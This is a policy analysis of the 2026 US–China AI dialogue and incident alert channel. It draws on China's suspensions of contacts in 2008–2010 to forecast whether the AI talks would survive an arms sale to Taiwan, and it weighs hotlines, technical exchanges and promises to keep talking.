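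On November 16, 2024, in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A few days later, China's defense minister refused to meet Lloyd Austin, citing arms sales to Taiwan. Xi was evidently willing to agree with an American president about AI while his government was protesting those sales. But the statement set up no meetings that China could have suspended afterward.

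When Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in the United States that September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry as saying it was held under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead. Economic officials have thus taken over a subject that diplomats and security officials handled in 2024.

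On September 20, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed that the two countries warn each other of AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the proposal left out export controls on chips and that Beijing had not yet answered. China accepted within a week. After Xi's state visit, both governments announced an incident channel and a standing dialogue, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump dislikes the term AI. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and China said "in November 2026". Neither gave a schedule for later exchanges.

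In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that there was still no public information on who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

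It is unclear whether the November session took place. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on November 19 would advance the dialogue. Five days after that meeting, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, still described the session as set for November. Neither government appears to have announced a session by early December.

Bessent says Trump and Xi widened the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military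 AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

| Channel | Who runs it | How often it meets | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dialogue | US Treasury; Chinese economic officials | Once in September; second session due in November | No second session announced |
| AI incident channel | Not disclosed | For alerts, with no scheduled meetings | Agreed in September; no public sign that it is working |
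| Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group (military, not specific to AI) | Pentagon and PLA | Annually | Met November 2–3; memorandum promised |

### What survived in 2008–2010

Four features might help predict which of these channels would survive a suspension: whether the PLA or a civilian ministry runs the channel, how visible its meetings are, whether China wants it for its own reasons, and whether a leaders' visit is near. The table applies the first three to contacts from 2008–2010. The entries for visibility and Chinese interest are judgments.

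| Contact | Run for China by | Visibility | China's own interest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks on missing American servicemen | PLA | Low | Unclear | Continued |
| Coordination against pirates off Somalia | PLA | Medium | Strong | Continued |
| S&ED, May 2010 | Civilian ministries | High | Strong | Held |
| Talks on arms control and the spread of weapons | Civilian ministry | Low | Weak | Canceled in 2008, postponed in 2010 |
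| Defense Consultative Talks | PLA | Medium | Mixed | Late in both suspensions |
| Gates's visit | PLA | High | Weak until late 2010 | Refused in June 2010, held in January 2011 |
| Visits by American war college groups, 2010 | PLA | Low | Weak | Refused |

The subject of the talks seems to have mattered more than which ministry ran them. China halted the Foreign Ministry's talks on weapons along with its military contacts, so civilian control alone did not protect a channel. It went ahead with the S&ED, where the two governments discussed trade and finance as well as security, and two of the other contacts that continued involved the PLA.

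Low visibility did little to protect exchanges from suspension either. China kept up the quiet talks on missing servicemen but turned away American war college groups, whose visits would have drawn little attention. It also let the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* visit Hong Kong, a highly visible military contact. Visibility probably matters most for meetings that would make a Chinese leader look friendly toward the Pentagon soon after an arms sale, such as a visit by the secretary of defense.

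China's own interest is the explanation that best fits which contacts it kept. Naval contact off Somalia and the S&ED both went ahead. The Chinese navy was protecting merchant ships off Somalia, and the S&ED dealt with an economic relationship that China could not easily do without. Of the other five contacts, only the talks on missing servicemen continued without interruption. China's stake in shipping and trade was plain before either suspension, and it avoided talks on nuclear weapons even when military relations were good. This evidence reduces the risk of circular reasoning, in which China's interest in a contact is inferred only from its decision to keep it.

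A planned leaders' visit is a better guide to when China will resume military contacts than to whether it will suspend them. China restored contacts in the months before Hu's state visit in January 2011, but not before his trip to Washington in April 2010 for a nuclear security summit. It kept refusing senior military visits for months after that summit. A full state visit, with its ceremonies and joint statements, gave Beijing a much stronger reason to settle disputes than a conference with dozens of other leaders.

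### Predictions for the AI channels

The AI Dialogue does fairly well on these features. Economic officials run it, and China has given its own reasons for wanting it. In September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called exchanges with Washington on AI "integral" to the stable relationship that Xi wants, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump spoke against global rules that might hold the technology back. In 2010 the Pentagon was clearly keener on exchanges than China was, which gave China something to withhold. Washington has been less eager on AI, although Bessent proposed the alert system.

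Guo's remark can also be read as a reason for concern, because if the dialogue is part of a good overall relationship, Beijing could stop it to show that the relationship is no longer good.

A rough starting point is China's response to the five packages worth more than $5 billion, those of 2008, 2010, 2011, 2019 and 2025. China suspended military contacts broadly after the first two and selectively after the third. It is not known to have suspended anything over the last two. A civilian dialogue should be safer than military contacts, and the recent cases are more relevant than the old ones. If Trump notified Congress of the $14 billion package, the chance that China would postpone an AI session and blame the sale might be about one in four. These more specific predictions also follow:

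- China would be more likely to put off the military working group or the promised memorandum than the AI Dialogue. The chance of some delay on the military side might be close to even.
- China would leave the incident channel formally open, as it did the Defense Telephone Link in 2008 and 2010. Whether anyone would answer is much harder to predict.
- Neither government would renounce the pledges on human control of weapons. They require no meetings, so breaking them off would cost China some reputation and cost Washington nothing.
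- If China did stop the AI Dialogue, it would resume before the military talks. In 2022 climate talks came back after about three months and the military channels after about fifteen.

The risk is likely to rise after mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. This will be their final summit of the year, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Until then, China has a reason to avoid a quarrel over AI, and Trump has a reason to hold back the arms package. If an arms sale followed early in 2027, China would have no upcoming summit as a reason for restraint unless the leaders had agreed on another visit by then.

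A suspension might also be hard to recognize. The dialogue has no regular schedule, so China could stop it by failing to agree on a date, as it did with the exchange of visits planned for 2010. But officials miss dates for routine reasons too. The November session may have been delayed while Washington was still holding back the arms package, in which case Taiwan is very unlikely to be the cause. A clearer sign would be China refusing to discuss AI while the surrounding trade consultations continued. That would mean Beijing was treating AI like arms control, and the prediction that the dialogue will survive would be wrong.

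### What a suspension would cost

If the AI Dialogue settled into quarterly meetings, about 91 days apart, a suspension would cancel roughly one meeting for every 91 days it lasted. The exact number would be the suspension's length in days divided by 91, rounded up or down depending on when the suspension started relative to the meeting schedule.

With meetings every 91 days, the dialogue would miss one or two during a suspension of 147 days, the shortest measure of the 2008 suspension. It would miss three or four during a suspension of 315 days, the time China took to return to the Defense Consultative Talks after the January 2010 package. The gap between meetings would be longer than the suspension. If the dialogue resumed on its old schedule, the gap would be nine months after two missed meetings and fifteen months after four.

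The September and November dates imply a faster pace of about one session every 61 days. At that rate, the dialogue would lose two or three sessions in a 147-day suspension and five or six in a 315-day one. An annual body might lose one or none. Frequent meetings make a suspension look worse, but they also let talks restart sooner and help both governments find out sooner that something is wrong.

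The main danger in suspending the incident channel is that an incident happens while nobody is answering, not that meetings are missed. If serious incidents happened at random about once a year, the chance of at least one would be about 33% in 147 days and 58% in 315 days. With four a year, the chances would be about 80% and 97%. Nobody knows the true rate, and the two governments have not publicly agreed on what counts as serious. Still, on these figures, keeping the incident channel open during a long suspension seems to matter more than saving any particular session of the dialogue.

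### Is 2008–2010 a good guide?

The best reason to think China might suspend AI talks is that they closely resemble arms control talks. Both deal with dangerous technology that each side would rather not describe in detail. Their benefits are uncertain and mostly lie in the future, so canceling a session does little immediate harm. China put off arms control talks in 2010 and again in 2024. The talks it halted in 2024 had met only once, and the AI Dialogue is also known to have met only once. Few officials' work depends on such a new channel, and China would have no established routine to break.

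China also seems to want much the same kind of leverage as before. CSIS, a Washington think tank, judges in *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) that Beijing wants to head off new tariffs and export controls while encouraging the United States to "manage" Taiwan. If American officials came to value the AI Dialogue, it would be an obvious thing for Beijing to withhold.

But two suspensions are very little evidence for a forecast, and China made both under Hu, when it had fewer ways to protest. It can now sanction arms makers or send its forces around Taiwan, and after the record package of December 2025 it did both and is not known to have halted any talks. Yet its greater power could also make it more willing to halt talks, because a government that needs less from Washington loses less by halting them. In 2022 China stopped even climate talks.

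The AI channels have little history, so one event in November is unusually important evidence. On November 16 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. The new limits affected Chinese AI far more directly than an arms sale would. Xi still met Trump three days later and, by Bessent's account, agreed on human involvement in military AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. But Xi was hosting more than a dozen other leaders that week and could hardly have refused to see Trump. If the AI Dialogue did miss its November date, the new restrictions are a more likely reason than Taiwan.

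Placing AI under the trade consultations probably shields the dialogue from quarrels over arms, since China did not stop economic talks over the packages of 2008 and 2010. The main weakness of this arrangement is that it exposes the dialogue to quarrels over tariffs and chips. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, reports that analysts saw the new chip restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal as threats to the truce. So the record from 2008–2010 may be a fair guide to what an arms sale would do to the AI Dialogue, but it may not cover the most likely cause of the dialogue's failure.

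### Technical contacts

One way to protect talks is to give them work that specialists on both sides want to continue, such as the exchange of testing methods that Bessent proposed. Another example comes from *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It proposes that the two governments start with a common scale of AI risks, because they cannot coordinate on serious loss of control over a model until they agree on what that means. In Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

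The record offers some support for this, since the talks on missing servicemen, which had a narrow task, continued in 2010. But China also refused briefings and student visits that year, so low rank and a technical subject don't guarantee that exchanges will continue.

American critics of military exchanges, such as Larry Wortzel, might object that China would again learn a great deal and reveal little. A detailed account of how an American laboratory tests its models could help a competitor, or show an attacker what the tests miss. Bessent himself insists that American laboratories must keep their lead, and calls that lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The two sides could share general methods and withhold the results, but then each would have to trust the other's account of how well its models had done.

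Unofficial contacts carry less of this risk. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) comes from CISS, a center at Tsinghua University in Beijing that has worked with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019. That work began before the 2022 suspension and was still producing reports after it. But China has also disrupted unofficial contacts, postponing the Sanya Initiative's 2010 meeting even though the commanders involved had retired.

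### Incident hotlines

Bessent wants each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. In its commentary, Yuyuan Tantian calls for much firmer rules on which incidents a government must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if it does not comply. It argues that without reports the two countries cannot build a record of cases or learn how the risks are changing.

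Firm rules would help with the problem Ambassador Prueher had in 2001, when nobody in Beijing would take his calls. An official with a written duty to accept an alert, and standing permission to acknowledge it, would not have to wait for the leadership to decide on a position. Regular test messages would also help, because calls are less alarming when people are used to receiving them. These measures would not oblige the other side to reply usefully.

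The rules would also be hard to enforce. A government that reports a runaway model admits that one of its companies has lost control, and it may reveal a weakness that others can exploit. Governments would be tempted to wait until the facts are clear, when the warning may no longer be useful. Penalties for late reporting could make this worse by discouraging governments from admitting that they knew. Washington may not want such rules anyway. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

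In Randall Schriver's view, the maritime safety agreement achieved little because the two sides wanted different things from it. An AI hotline is more likely to help with an escaped model that threatens both countries, since neither gains from letting it spread, than with a cyberattack that one side suspects the other of ordering. An alert about such an attack would amount to an accusation, and the suspected government would have good reason to deny it or keep quiet.

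### A promise to keep talking

The most direct proposal is for both governments to agree in advance not to suspend certain talks over other disputes. Gates in 2009 and Michael Schiffer in 2011 called for something like this in military relations, but China never accepted the principle. The published results of the September 2026 summit include no such agreement for AI. Xinhua's list of them includes the promised military memorandum and the incident channel, but no commitment to use either during a dispute.

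But such a promise could fail just when it was needed. The 1998 maritime safety agreement required meetings, and China canceled them in 2007 and 2022. David Finkelstein's explanation for the suspensions also implies that a promise alone would change little, because governments break off contacts they can do without. The United States might not want to bind itself either, since it broke off or cut back military contacts itself in 1989 and 2001.

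A narrower promise seems more realistic. The two governments could agree only to keep the incident channel staffed and to acknowledge every alert within a fixed number of hours, while remaining free to postpone the AI Dialogue. China could still cancel a meeting to protest an arms sale. Breaking the promise would mean ignoring a warning about a dangerous model, which would be harder to justify at home or abroad than postponing a meeting.

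Some of the work could also move out of the bilateral relationship, as happened with the patrols off Somalia. China says the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and Yuyuan Tantian's commentary calls for more countries to have a voice. Trump's opposition to global rules makes this unlikely for now. The commentary also reports a suggestion by Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, that his state could build trust with China first while the federal government moves more slowly. California is home to many of the leading AI companies, so it could learn something useful from such exchanges. But it does not represent the American armed forces or control chip exports, and Washington might well see the contacts as a Chinese attempt to bypass it.

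Shirley Kan's advice to the Pentagon, to make fewer "eager requests", would require the least sacrifice. American officials could propose dates for the AI Dialogue without treating each session as an achievement, and if China stopped the dialogue, they could decline to offer anything to restart it. They would have to accept that some sessions might not happen, which would be easier if the incident channel already worked without those sessions.
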